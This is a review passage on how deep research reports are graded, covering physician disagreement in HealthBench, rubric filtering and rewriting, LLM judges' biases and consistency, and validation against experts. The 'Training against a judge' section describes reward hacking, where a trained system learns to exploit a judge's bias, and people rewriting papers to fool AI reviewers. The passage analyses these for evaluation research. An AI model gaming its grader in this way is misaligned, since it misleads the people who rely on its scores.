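HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, in which physicians mark a model's replies against set criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks from 186 physicians. Each case consists of one reply and one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the marks into three parts:

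- **Physician, 2.4%:** some physicians are stricter than others.
- **Criterion, 15.8%:** some criteria are harder to meet than others.
- **Individual case, 81.8%:** everything else, including chance.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad replies that both physicians recognised. Nearly all cases had two physicians, so the variance within cases is about half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, which is roughly 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Even so, neither unusually strict physicians nor a few bad criteria can explain most of the disagreement. The choice of criterion accounted for only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

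Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at conversations that physicians had labelled, in a separate process, by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Medical ambiguity had no detectable link with disagreement. Its odds ratio was 1.01, compared with 2.55 for missing context or ambiguous wording. The margin of error for medical ambiguity runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

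This is strong evidence against assuming that graders disagree because experts dispute the science. Developers should first check whether the task gives enough information. A question about magnesium, for example, could specify the dose, the timing and the patients. Adding such details would probably remove only part of the disagreement, because the uncertainty labels explained 3.4% of the variation.

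The finding may not fully apply to reports on contested research. The physicians who assigned the labels had agreed that the medicine was ambiguous, whereas the reviewers in the magnesium experiment disagreed about whether a benefit had already been shown. Physicians can also agree that a short reply admits uncertainty even if they disagree about the right treatment.

No physician marked the same case twice, so the data cannot distinguish considered disagreement from lapses of attention. Such lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

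### Keeping only the criteria on which judges agree

A developer can deal with disagreement between judges by deleting the criteria they disagree on. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, collected reports from ten deep research products on 104 financial questions and had language models write 14,450 criteria from them. They kept a criterion only if three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on whether each of the ten reports met it. This left 3,687 criteria, about a quarter. They then removed those that every report met or every report failed, which left 2,600.

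Luan and colleagues did this to avoid the cost of experts and to make scores reproducible, which is hard when judges interpret a criterion differently. They preferred a small, reliable set to a large, noisy one. They also compared the model judges with three financial analysts on 4,052 marks. The models agreed with the analysts at least as well as the analysts agreed with one another. When each group was unanimous, the two groups gave the same answer 98.7% of the time.

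However, the surviving criteria may no longer represent what makes a report good. In a test where one model marked the same reports three times, it gave the same answer each time on 93% of criteria about following instructions and 90% of those about insight. This small difference compounds because a criterion survives only if the judges agree on it for all ten reports. If three different judges were unanimous at those rates, and each report were independent, 48% of the instruction criteria would survive (0.93^10), compared with 35% of the insight criteria. The actual survival rate was only 26%, so the three judges evidently disagreed more than one model did with itself, and the gap between the two types of criteria could be larger.

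For magnesium, this filter would probably keep a criterion for whether a report gives the number of patients in ISIS-4, but remove one for whether it gives the trial a justified amount of weight. A system could then rank first without anyone having tested its judgement on the main point of dispute.

The analysts' marks show that the filter removes both bad criteria and good ones. The analysts also disagreed on 60% of the 616 marks on which the models were not unanimous. On the other 40%, all three analysts gave the same answer, so the models' disagreement had not come from a dispute among experts. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter discards some criteria that people find clear. They also say that "gold" means the final set is reproducible and informative, not that every criterion is correct.

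A similar selection can happen before anyone writes a rubric. *Xpertbench* includes only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excludes those that rely on subjective preference. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it could exclude many of the questions on which experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### Rewriting disputed criteria

Rewriting a disputed criterion keeps its subject in the rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested such rewriting with five language models as judges. They split each rubric into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. Claude saw the examples that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons, but no human marks. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

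Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. The table shows the results for a set of news summaries that experts had already scored.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

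Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another, but not detectably more with the experts. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with a margin of error from −0.037 to 0.021, so it may have risen or fallen slightly. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement, though Claude had rewritten only five of the 34 criteria on HealthBench.

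Han and Kim's explanation is that Claude had no way to know which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts intended. It could choose a clear meaning that all the judges followed but the experts did not share. Three of the five judges were also Claude models, which may have made them more likely to accept its reading.

Clearer wording can still fix simple mistakes. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a reply asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply failed this criterion because it asked such questions, but then recorded the criterion as met.

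But suppose a rubric asks whether a report "weighs the magnesium trials appropriately", and the judges disagree. If an editor changed this to "gives most weight to the largest trial", the judges would probably agree more, but the editor would have sided with those who trust ISIS-4 over the pooled small trials. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human marks or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. For magnesium, that decision would depend on which experts supplied the marks.

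## Language models as judges

In most automated graders, a language model applies the rubric to each report. Developers also use these LLM judges without a rubric, asking how good a report is or which of two is better. Recent experiments suggest that current models are very good at finding faults in research papers, but that their scores and verdicts are much less dependable.

### Scores and comparisons

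In single-report scoring, the prompt contains the question, one report and instructions, and the model returns a number such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two reports, and the model picks the better one or declares a tie. A developer can rank many reports by sorting their scores or by fitting a statistical model to the wins and losses.

A single score depends heavily on how lenient the judge is, so a fixed pass mark would set a different standard for each judge. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 research papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The strictest reviewer rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, and the most generous rated 99% that way. For comparison, the machine learning conference ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026.

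A badly calibrated judge may still rank papers usefully. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate papers from their abstracts. When a rating of 6 or more counted as acceptance, Cohen's kappa was only 0.046. Moving the cut-off so that the model rejected about the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.288. GPT-4o-mini is an old and cheap model, so current judges may do much better, but they would still need a suitable cut-off.

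Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because one judge applies the same standard to both reports, but it requires many more judgements. Twenty reports form 190 pairs. Because judges can favour whichever report comes first, careful developers run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same report wins both times. This takes 380 judgements, compared with 20 for scoring each report separately. A comparison also cannot show that both reports are bad.

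If two equally careful reports reach opposite conclusions on a contested question about magnesium, a judge that has to pick one may pick the report whose conclusion it is biased toward. Allowing ties helps only if the judge actually declares a tie in such cases.

### What the judge needs to see

A language model given only a report to judge has to check it against what it learned in training. That may be enough for a famous trial like ISIS-4, but not for an obscure trial or one published after the training data ends. On a disputed question, it may also favour the view that was most common in its training data.

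Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much access to sources matters by giving the same judges the same outputs with and without the sources behind them. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had found did not give enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

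Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one set of claims, they measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flagged and the share of sound claims it did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5. The worst judge with access to the source scored 0.775, while the best judge without it scored 0.587. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for access to the sources before a better judge.

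A judge needed only the 11% of the source text most relevant to the claims to find 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Using only those passages would greatly reduce the computation needed to check long reports, but it would not help with omissions. If a report on magnesium leaves out the ISIS-4 trial, the passages closest to its claims will probably be about other trials.

A reference answer was a poor substitute for the source. On news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, meaning that more of the judge's complaints were unfounded. References helped on questions with a single answer. A published review of magnesium is more like a news summary, because a judge could mistake a defensible difference from the review for an error.

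These results come from a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed, but the measurements are more convincing, and the main result is easy to believe. Even complete sources would not settle a dispute, though. Eight reviewers read all 23 magnesium trials and split evenly, and a judge with the same trials would be in the same position.

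### Position, length and confidence

A judge makes an error when it misjudges quality because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. It is biased when a feature irrelevant to quality systematically changes its verdicts. The two can look the same in a single verdict, so researchers usually test for bias by changing only that feature.

Yin, Wu and colleagues tested three judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). To test for position bias, they swapped the order of two answers and counted how often the judge made the same choice. In the other tests, the wrong answer had an unfair advantage, such as sounding certain while the correct answer sounded hesitant, or citing an invented study while the correct answer cited nothing.

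| Judge | Same choice in both orders | Right despite a longer wrong answer | Right despite a confident wrong answer | Right despite invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 76.4% | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Invented citations often misled these judges, though confidence alone seldom did. This susceptibility to invented citations is a serious weakness for grading deep research reports, which are full of citations. Warning Claude about the bias in advance raised its score on the invented-citation test from 78.8% to 90.6%. Asking it to criticise its own verdict afterwards raised the score only to 84.4%. It typically identified the citation as fabricated but still reported no bias in its original choice.

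The table does not show how often the judges would have been wrong without any added bias. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by counting only verdicts that were correct before they introduced the bias. They tested two models from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11.2% of these verdicts when the wrong answer became longer, 9.6% when the order changed and 5.9% when the wrong answer became more assertive. For o4-mini, the figures were 30.5%, 9.1% and 10.3%.

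Bias probably did not cause all of these changes. Across all 12 types of bias in the study, Claude changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. A pure bias towards the worse answer would not produce the corrections, so the judge must also have been somewhat unstable.

All of these tests use answers that are definitely better or worse, and they deliberately make length and confidence irrelevant. In a report on magnesium, both matter, because a longer report may explain the trials better and a confident one may be overstating the evidence. A judge that ignored tone completely would miss such overstatement, which is one of the worst faults a report like this can have.

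### Missing faults in research reports

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale and IBM, tests judges on deep research itself. The researchers had a language model insert a single fault into each of a set of finished reports and records of systems doing research. Two people checked that the fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. A judge scored the two versions separately and passed if it scored the original higher. The table shows how often five of the 14 judges passed.

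| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in using search and other tools | Faults in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

No judge passed more than 55% of the time in any of the three categories. A tie counts as a failure, and two long reports that differ in one passage may easily get the same score, so a pass rate near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judges were guessing. Judges did better when they evaluated single steps or passages, which suggests that part of the problem is scoring a whole report with one number.

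OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so current judges may miss fewer faults. But the test is easier in one respect than grading a contested synthesis, because each fault is in a known place and two people could agree that it is there. A report can give too little weight to ISIS-4 throughout without any single passage being wrong.

### Repeating the same judgement

Judges can also score the same text differently each time they read it. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an experiment by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, in which several models each reviewed 200 ICLR submissions ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. However, all ten scores were within one point of each other for at least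 91.5% of papers.

Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. That seems too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a strict test. If every paper were equally easy to score, a model with a 94.5% chance of giving its usual score each time would pass the test on about 57% of papers. Human experts can be inconsistent too, like the pathologists who re-examined biopsies.

A model's scores for the same paper can stay within a point of each other and still be uninformative if nearly every paper gets the same score. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers. Its scores for the same paper had an average standard deviation of only 0.23, but its scores for different papers were also close together, so the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation that reflects real differences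 between papers, was only 0.417.

Averaging several runs is an obvious way to reduce random noise in a judge's ratings, and it is affordable, since the reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost an average of 5.8 cents each. With GPT-4o-mini, averaging two ratings raised kappa from 0.288 to 0.349, but averaging three gave 0.322, so most of the remaining disagreement was not random noise. Researchers can also measure the noise first. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), each judge reviewed ten papers ten times, which let the researchers tell whether rewriting a paper changed its score by more than chance would.

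A new version of the judge can change the scores too. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues against treating such scores as stable measurements and recommends recording the model version and rechecking any pass mark. This also applies to league tables of deep research systems, where a system's score may change when the developer updates the judge, even if the system's reports stay the same.

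### Two limits on correcting a judge

Developers can try to correct a judge with a small number of human marks. Experts mark a sample of items, the judge marks thousands, and the developer uses the sample to estimate and remove the judge's average error. In 2024 Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this method can at best halve the number of human marks needed.

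If the judge's marks are free and unlimited, the number of human marks needed for the same precision is:

marks needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × marks needed without it

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones. Suppose that 90 of a system's 100 claims are right and the judge also marks 90 of the 100 correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones. Then ρ² is about 0.44, and 56 human marks can replace 100. If the judge instead accepts five false claims and rejects five true ones, ρ² is about 0.20 and the developer still needs 80. In the best case, the reduction in human marks approaches one half as both the system and the judge approach perfect accuracy.

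The limit assumes that every item has a correct mark and that the goal is an unbiased estimate of the system's average score. A judge that is more accurate than the system, perhaps because it has access to the sources, may save more expert marking. The magnesium question may have no correct mark, in which case the correction would only move the judge's average towards the views of whichever experts marked the sample.

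The second limit concerns biases such as a preference for long reports. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine a common way of removing such a bias from pairwise comparisons. It assumes that the probability that the judge prefers report A, shown first, to report B is:

P(A preferred) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ)

In this formula, θ is a report's quality, x is 1 for a long report and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's preference for length, and κ is its preference for the report shown first. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

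Suppose a long report beats a short one 73% of the time, with κ at zero. The long report may be one unit better, with no length bias (θ_A − θ_B = 1, c = 0), or the reports may be equally good, with a length bias of one unit (θ_A − θ_B = 0, c = 1). Both explanations predict 73%. Adding more reports doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because adding any amount to the quality of every long report and subtracting it from c leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

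More comparisons therefore do not help separate a report's quality from the judge's bias. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about how to separate the two. A judge's preference for whichever report it sees first can be separated from quality, because a developer can show the judge the same pair in both orders.

Developers who correct for length usually assume, often without saying so, that length is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helps when this is roughly true but does harm once the correlation passes a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setup. The correction greatly improved the choice of best answers for five of the cheap judges but made no difference for the most capable models, which showed little length bias.

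The proof assumes that each report can have any quality and has only one length. A developer can avoid its conclusion by showing the judge the same content at two lengths, so that quality stays fixed while length changes. The developer can also collect trusted human judgements on ten or more items and check whether the correction brings the judge closer to them.

Separating a judge's bias from real differences in quality is harder on a contested question. A synthesis is hard to shorten without losing content, because much of its length often comes from qualifications. The problem is worse if the suspected bias is towards a conclusion rather than length. If the judge rates reports that reject magnesium above reports that favour it, the comparisons cannot show whether the higher-rated reports are better or the judge is biased against magnesium. A developer cannot reverse a report's conclusion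 without changing its quality, and the experts who could supply trusted judgements disagree about the conclusion.

### Ambiguity collapse

A judge also has to decide what a criterion means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term should mean. The paper also applies the phrase to vague terms, such as "tall", which have one meaning but no clear boundary.

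Suppose a language model has to judge whether a report on magnesium "gives strong evidence appropriate weight". "Strong" could refer to a trial's size, its design or how closely its patients match those a doctor will treat. If the model interprets it as size, it will mark down a report that gives more weight to the smaller trials because treatment began earlier in them. The score will not show which meaning the model used, and a reader may take it for a neutral measure of quality.

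Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that human markers also have to choose a meaning, and that models often need to settle on one interpretation to be useful. But they see three differences: one model can apply its interpretation to a vast number of cases, people tend to treat its output as the final answer, and there is usually no identifiable author or appeal procedure. A panel of cardiologists might argue about what "strong" means and record the disagreement, while a thousand runs of the same model judge might all use the same meaning.

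The argument is mostly conceptual and does not show how often reducing an ambiguity to one meaning distorts scores. A developer can reduce the problem by asking the judge to state which meaning it used, or to score the report under each plausible meaning. If the scores barely differ, the ambiguity does not matter much.

### AI reviews that beat expert reviews

The strongest evidence for model judges comes from peer review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to comment on academics' drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

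The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no other tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. King and Worthington then measured the quality of the reviews in several ways:

- **A model's preference:** GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared each AI review with a human one, both overall and in up to seven areas such as methods and use of sources. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders.
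- **Ratings:** GPT-5.5 also rated each review from 0 to 10.
- **Editors' preferences:** three former journal editors each compared the same ten pairs without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model.
- **Accuracy:** the researchers checked the reviews' claims against the papers and looked for invented sources.

The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every measure. In a later check where GPT-5.5 could also see the paper, it chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews did, and cited no invented sources.

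One objection is that a model may prefer text written by another model. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and also compared reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their advantage in both cases. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other criticisms: a language model generated the areas of comparison, few of the papers were qualitative, and the editors may not have specialized in the papers' subjects. These concerns are reasonable, but they seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, particularly in accuracy.

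Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a smaller advantage when scientists judged each comment in a review separately. On the full review, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer for 48.6% of papers. GPT-5.2 is older than the model King and Worthington used, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Part of this should carry over to grading a synthesis. A model that can find weaknesses across a whole paper can probably notice that a report on magnesium ignores ISIS-4, or that it dismisses one small trial and relies on another. A developer can check each criticism separately, and a criticism can be useful even if nobody knows whether magnesium works.

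But rapidPeer reviewers help authors improve a draft without having to decide whether it deserves publication, and Turner points out that the results do not address that decision. A grader has to reach a verdict, and models still disagree widely in their verdicts. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, depending on the model.

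Published articles can still have serious problems, so some of the harsh verdicts may be right. But the models read the same articles, so problems in the articles don't easily explain why the models disagreed. A synthesis grader based on one of these models could be very strict or very lenient, depending on which one the developer chose.

Agreement between models would not be fully reassuring either. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper against automated peer review, reports that AI reviewers agree with each other too much and so offer a narrower range of perspectives than human reviewers. Models can therefore make similar criticisms while applying very different standards for acceptance. If several models judged a synthesis on magnesium, they might all overlook the same argument.

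### Training against a judge

When a judge's score becomes a training reward, a small bias can have large effects. In ordinary testing, the judge scores reports that are already written, but in training, as with *DEEPRUBRIC*, the system adapts its reports to whatever the judge rewards. If the judge scores confident conclusions slightly higher, the system will probably learn to write more of them.

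A simple calculation shows why the problem can grow. Suppose that a report's score is its real quality plus a bonus for some irrelevant feature, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. If training favours reports with high scores, the expected share of the gain that comes from real quality is:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of the bonus)

Early in training, the reports may differ a lot in quality. If the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the bonus, 80% of the gain is real. Later, most of the reports may be about equally good. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25 and that of the bonus stays the same, only 20% is real. The system then has smaller differences in quality to learn from, even though the judge is no more biased than before.

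Some of a judge's faults matter less in training. Random noise tends to average out over thousands of reports, and leniency does no harm if training compares several reports on the same question, because it raises all their scores equally. But a preference for one side does not average out. If the judge gives an extra half point to reports that reject magnesium, the system can raise its reward by rejecting magnesium every time, without making a factual error.

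People can also exploit a judge deliberately. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, describes this problem in tools that assess research. *Position* reports that automated rewriting of a paper can significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. A judge that is accurate on ordinary reports may be much less accurate on reports written to score well.

Kumar and colleagues tested a related situation in which a model revised its answer after reading a judge's comments. On tasks with precise instructions, the original answers met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the revised answers met only 70%, and further rounds made them worse. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, its answers met 87%. Feedback also made answers to factual questions worse when the judge saw the question but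 not the source, which is how a developer might set up a judge for research reports.

Revising the answer with a correct list of the requirements it had failed raised the result to 90%. The lesson about feedback should apply to training as well. For a report on magnesium, a developer could correctly list wrong figures and missing trials, but not errors in how much weight the report gives each trial.

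## Testing the grader against human experts

Developers usually defend an automated grader by showing that its scores match experts' judgements. On a contested question, the experts often disagree. How closely the grader matches them then depends on which experts the developer asks, which reports the experts compare and which answers the rating form allows.

### Experts and ScholarQA-CS2

Hwang and colleagues tested ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer science questions from real users that several of them had helped to develop. Its grader uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to give each report four scores, then averages them. Answer recall is the share of required points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. The other two scores are versions of citation precision and citation recall. Another model writes the list of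 required points. When experts ranked three such lists for the same question, they preferred the benchmark's list in 70% of its comparisons and a list written by people in 28%.

Five experts ranked reports from six systems in 200 sets of three, according to their own preferences and with ties allowed. Each set gives three pairs, so the rankings produced 600 pairs, each judged by two experts.

The two experts gave the same answer on 55.0% of pairs. The grader's agreement with them, averaged over the two experts, was 51.6% across all pairs and 62.4% on the pairs where the experts agreed. Random guessing would match an expert a third of the time, because each pair has three possible answers. No grader could have exceeded 77.5% across all pairs, because it could match only one expert on the 45% where they disagreed.

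Kendall's tau-b between the grader's ranking and the experts' was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Ranking systems is easier because averaging over many questions cancels some of the noise. Much of the mismatch came from Elicit, which the grader ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation across systems rises to 0.70. The experts may have disliked how Elicit's reports looked after Hwang and colleagues converted every report to a common format.

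Changing the judge model made little difference. With five other setups, using models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but the 77.5% ceiling would still apply.

### Ties

Much of the experts' disagreement was about whether either report was better. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%.

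The calculation must have been slightly different, because half credit on the remaining 45% of pairs could add at most 22.5 points. Full credit for pairs where exactly one expert declared a tie would fit the figure. Those pairs would then make up 27.9% of the total, and the two experts would have picked opposite winners on only 17.1%. Whatever the method, the experts seem to have directly contradicted each other much less often than the 55.0% suggests.

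The grader's scores are almost never exactly equal, so Hwang and colleagues treated two scores as a tie if they were close enough. They set the cut-off so that the grader produced about as many ties as the experts did. This is reasonable, but it means the cut-off uses some information from the experts' answers.

### Which systems the developer compares

The same grader can look better or worse than a human expert depending on which systems' reports it compares. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for several groups of systems.

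| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Grader with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The grader's agreement with the experts is 12 points lower than their agreement with each other on the two best systems, but almost 11 points higher on the best and worst systems. A developer who validated the grader on the best and worst systems could say that it beats a human expert, but anyone choosing between two strong systems needs the result for the two best.

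Agreement figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Among the figures Hwang and colleagues list, DeepResearch Bench reported 71.3% agreement between grader and experts and 68.4% between experts, using four systems. ResearchQA reported 75% between grader and experts and 84% between experts, using three systems.

### Preferences, criteria and depth of expertise

An expert's overall preference reveals little about whether each of the grader's four scores measures what it should, so in two smaller experiments, experts also rated the reports on each quality separately. In one, four experts judged reports on 20 questions in or near their own fields. In the other, five experts each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. Hwang and colleagues call the first group near-experts and the second deep experts.

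The grader's answer recall score matched the near-experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but it matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3%. The score therefore measured coverage moderately well, but coverage did not determine which report they preferred. Experts also weighted the qualities differently. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance, so no single weighted average could match both.

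Citation scores also matched people's judgments better in a more controlled test. Fifteen researchers and the model judged whether citations fully supported the same 80 claims, and the researchers agreed with the model on 69% of them. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected.

The grader's overall score matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' on 57.3%. Tau-b was 0.50 for near-experts and 0.25 for deep experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but not how a specialist would. This is plausible, since a specialist may notice a missing paper that others would not. But the evidence is thin. The percentages come from 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, so the gap could easily be chance, and the two experiments used different questions and partly different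 systems. On relevance, the grader's marks were closer to the deep experts' (54.7%) than to the near-experts' (43.3%).

In a follow-up on these mismatches, Hwang and colleagues took 20 reports with especially large disagreements and asked the experts to reconsider 151 passages on whose relevance they and the model had differed. The experts could keep their original mark, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own mark only 15 to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The experts could often read the model's reasons, which may have persuaded some of them. Still, all 151 passages would lower the grader's agreement score, although the experts kept their own mark on only about one in six.

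### Judges that match experts better than another expert does

Several studies found that a model judge agrees with experts at least as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts mark whether model-written answers to 101 tasks met set criteria. Luan and colleagues made a similar comparison with three financial analysts. In *ICBCBench*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had analysts and researchers at many institutions score financial reports. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees to compare pairs of machine-written reports on small AI experiments.

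| Study | What the raters decided | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | kappa 0.603 and 0.605 (two judges) | kappa 0.589 |
| Luan and colleagues | Whether a report meets a criterion | 84.8%, kappa 0.694 | 81.1%, kappa 0.622 |
| Li and colleagues | Scores, converted to the better of two reports | 72.9% | 71.1% |
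| Artiles and colleagues | Which of two reports is better | 68% | 58% |

The first two studies used yes-or-no criteria, and Akyürek and colleagues told their rubric writers that most readers should agree on whether an answer met each one. This is a good way to write a rubric, but it leaves out much of what experts dispute. The result also depended on which model was the judge, and a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a kappa of only 0.535.

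Li and colleagues removed the samples on which the experts' scores were least consistent, which left 36 samples on 15 questions. This probably made the comparison harder for the judge, because it raised the experts' agreement with each other. But the study therefore provides little evidence about questions on which experts are badly divided.

Artiles and colleagues found the widest gap. They had five people judge each of ten pairs of reports, and the judge, GPT-5.5, sided with the majority on eight of the ten. With so few pairs, the 68% agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the judge may not have matched people better than they matched each other. The reports also described new experiments, not a body of literature.

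### Predicting the majority

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it knows no more than they do. Suppose that five experts compare two reports, and three prefer the first while two prefer the second. Of the ten possible pairs of experts, three pairs agree on the first report and one agrees on the second, so the rate of agreement between experts is 40%. A judge that sides with the majority agrees with three of the five experts, or 60%.

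The same thing happens in larger groups. If a share p of the experts takes the majority side, a judge that always takes that side agrees with a share p of them. Two experts picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The judge's advantage is the difference:

advantage = p − p² − (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with individual experts at least as often as they agree with each other. The gap is largest when three-quarters of the experts are on one side and the rest are on the other. The judge then agrees with 75% of the experts, who agree with each other 62.5% of the time.

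This could explain the result from Artiles and colleagues. If every participant picked a winner, only a few ways of splitting the votes on ten pairs would produce 58% agreement. Under any of those splits, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with 72 to 78% of participants. The actual judge reached 68%, so the result doesn't show that it detected anything the majority missed.

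In *ICBCBench*, two experts' scores for the same report differed by 15.36 points out of 100 on average, while the model judges' scores differed from the experts' by 12.20. If experts' scores are normally distributed around a shared average, a judge that always gave that average would differ from a single expert by 15.36/√2, or about 10.9 points. So the judges' smaller deviation is what we would expect from a good guess at the average. Scores from different models differed by only 5.83 points, which Li and colleagues describe as "super-human scoring stability", but models that agree with each other can still all be wrong in the same direction.

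The comparison can even be meaningless. The eight magnesium reviewers split evenly, so two of them chosen at random would agree only 43% of the time. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with them 50% of the time on average, and would pass the test.

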